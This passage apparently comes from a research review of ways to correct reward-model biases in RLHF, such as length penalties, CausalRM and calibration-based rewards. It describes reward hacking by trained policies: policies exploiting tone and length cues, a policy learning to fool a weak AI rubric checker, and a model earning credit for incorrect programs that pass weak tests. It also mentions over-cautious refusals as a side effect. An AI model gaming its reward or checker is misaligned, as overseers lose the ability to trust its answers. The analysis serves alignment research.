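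Like style control on leaderboards, this separation can fail to reward longer answers for useful detail. It may also favour the shorter of two equally informative answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of separation made a reward model worse at predicting raters' choices. The model's error rate more than doubled on prompts where raters wanted a longer answer. Separating tone from content could also make a reward model less accurate, because hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones.

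*ODIN* also requires developers to name and measure a cue. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides newer causal methods into those that weaken unwanted features and those that strengthen intended ones. Some of these methods, such as CausalRM, don't require a list of unwanted features. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained CausalRM on mathematics and dialogue.

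CausalRM splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second scorer predicts raters' choices from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. This should leave the unused part with only information irrelevant to the choices. A further training term requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation, which prevents the model from making the predictions fail simply by discarding information. Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, better policies after training, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

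However, CausalRM treats information as relevant if it helps predict what raters chose. If raters chose confident answers because they mistook confidence for accuracy, tone helps predict their choices, so training will tend to move tone into the part that determines the reward. The method might remove a shortcut that arose while the reward model was learning, but it can't detect one that the raters used themselves.

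### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues tested a simpler correction in full reinforcement learning. They trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length:

r_new = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

The trial used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The penalty is heavy at λ = 8, where cutting 10 tokens raises the reward by 0.8 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters prefer an answer with that advantage 69% of the time.

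| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the penalty at λ = 8, the model gave shorter answers, as intended, but it answered fewer open questions correctly and its confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty seems to have caused these changes. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady at λ = 8, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

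Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where suppressing one cue leads the policy to exploit another. They point out that hedges add words and that reward models already penalise hedging, so a length penalty further trains the policy to drop hedges.

Suppose a hedge makes the correct Suez answer 12 tokens longer than the confident wrong one. In the earlier example, the correct answer scored 0.65 higher with the raters who checked more facts. At λ = 8, the length penalty subtracts 0.96 points for the extra tokens, so the wrong answer scores 0.31 higher. At β = 1, training would then raise the share of confident wrong answers from 50% to 58%, whereas without the penalty it would have lowered their share to 34%.

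The experiment doesn't establish that mechanism. The gap between average confidence and accuracy on open questions grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. A heavy penalty might have made the model's open answers worse while barely changing its stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model's confident answers earned more reward, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The 41% accuracy figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

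A length penalty does not always lead to overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite another team's tests of a similar penalty, in which the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. In their own experiment, Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy.

### Why tests on fixed answers can't settle the question

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking that its scores no longer follow the cue and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. But the policy will write its own answers, and the effect of the correction depends on what correlates with the cue in those answers.

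The earlier formula for how training changes a trait makes this precise. Under weak optimization pressure, the change in the average of any property g is approximately β Cov(g, r), with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. If the reward contains one point per unit of length and a correction removes it, the average of g changes by

−β Cov(g, length).

If a starting model's longer answers hedge more, confidence covaries negatively with length, so removing the reward for length makes the trained policy more confident. If its longer answers are also better, removing that reward lowers quality too. Lamparth and colleagues used a simplified mathematical setting, in which this formula is exact, to construct four starting models that lead to different outcomes with the same corrected reward model. The table adapts their cases to a model whose longer answers may hedge more.

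| Longer answers from the starting model | Effect on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, with no more hedging | None | Rises | Bias removed |
| Worse, with more hedging | Rises | Rises | Improvement with a new bias |
| Slightly better, with more hedging | Rises | Falls | Bias moved |
| Better, with no more hedging | None | Falls | Overcorrection |

The reward model and the fixed test answers are the same in all four cases, so every test result is the same. Adding more test answers or knowing the true quality of each one doesn't help, because the missing information is about the answers that the policy will write.

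Fixed tests can still help developers choose between reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on labels with varying amounts of noise. Test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-N selection worked and 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning worked. But high accuracy on such a test doesn't guarantee that a particular correction has removed a bias.

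Lamparth and colleagues found the same problem when they re-tested a published correction that estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. When they pooled answers to many general requests, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But a developer who picks the best of 64 answers compares only answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and for three of the five reward models the correlation changed from positive to negative, so shorter answers tended to score higher.

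Fein and colleagues' activation method did better in the same re-test, which Fein co-authored. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models. The newly selected answers beat those chosen without the correction only 51.5% to 54.4% of the time for four of the models, and 46.2% of the time for the fifth.

### Thirty published corrections and the missing checks

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence that it had removed a bias without creating another. In five cases, the quality of the final answers fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the re-tests just described. Another 12 corrections improved the final answers, but too little was reported about other cues. For the remaining 13, the effect on final answers either wasn't measured or wasn't separated from the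 effects of other changes. The resulting policy's confidence wasn't measured for any of the 30.

Twelve of the corrections still produced better answers by the measures in their own papers, and a developer might reasonably accept a small new bias in exchange. But in this survey, claims to have "removed" length bias usually rested on evidence about length alone.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend several checks:

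- Use the corrected reward model to select answers or train a policy, and examine the answers that result.
- Measure correctness, along with length, confidence and sycophancy, even if the correction targets only one of these.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.
- Report how widely the reward scores are spread before and after the correction. Rankings don't reveal a change of scale, which alters the effective optimization pressure.
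- If quality falls, try a weaker version of the correction. If a weaker version helps, the full one went too far. If none helps, the cue probably carried useful information.

A correction that passes all these checks could still have shifted the bias to a cue that nobody measured. The checks also require a way to judge correctness that doesn't depend on the reward model. If the researchers' own judge favours confident answers, they may mistake a harmful change for an improvement.

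### Rewards for checked answers

For some tasks, a developer can reward correctness directly. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run code against tests, then give 1 point for success and 0 for failure. For the Suez question, it would look for 1869. "It was 1869" and "I think it was 1869" would earn the same reward, so the policy would gain nothing by sounding sure.

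*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring encourages models to guess when it gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing, so guessing is better than admitting doubt whenever p is above zero.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than some percentage sure, and deducting points for errors to match. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The average reward for answering is

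p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means losing 1 point for an error, 75% means losing 3, and 90% means losing 9. With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 60% sure of the canal's date would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues aimed this proposal mainly at the benchmarks that developers use to compare models, since most of them give no credit for admitting ignorance.

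A reward can also encourage a model to state exactly how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a probability q that it was right. The reward was

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q = p. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% and only 0.20 by claiming certainty. The reward for stating the true chance is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This avoids the weakness of Leng and colleagues' adjusted scores, which encourage extreme claims.

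In Damani and colleagues' trials, this reward improved models' calibration without reducing their accuracy, including on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse. These trials are better evidence for a remedy than most tests of corrected reward models, because they tested the trained models' own answers.

### Where checkable answers run out

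These rewards require a known correct answer or a reliable way to test answers. These are often available for mathematics, programming and short factual questions. A page of medical advice that makes twenty claims is much harder to check, and a request for help with a difficult letter may have no single correct answer. Automatic checks would help most when an answer is hard to verify, because raters are then most likely to fall back on tone, but that is also when such checks are least available.

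An automatic check can also be too easy to pass. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest tests, and people later accepted more of its incorrect programs. A check on the final answer can reward a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

Developers can use an AI model to check answers that a simple program can't, but the policy can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a weak AI checker decided whether answers met the criteria in a rubric. Early in training, stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the checker had newly credited. By the end, they rejected 65%. The policy had learned to earn credit with answers that matched the criteria only partially or vaguely.

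A general-purpose chatbot may need both checked rewards and human preferences, and the preferences can undo the incentive to be honest about uncertainty. In the example above, a model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.16 points by stating 60% instead of claiming certainty. If raters prefer the certain version 55% of the time, a reward model that matches their preferences will score that version 0.20 points higher. If a developer adds the two rewards with equal weight, the model gets a higher total reward for claiming certainty.
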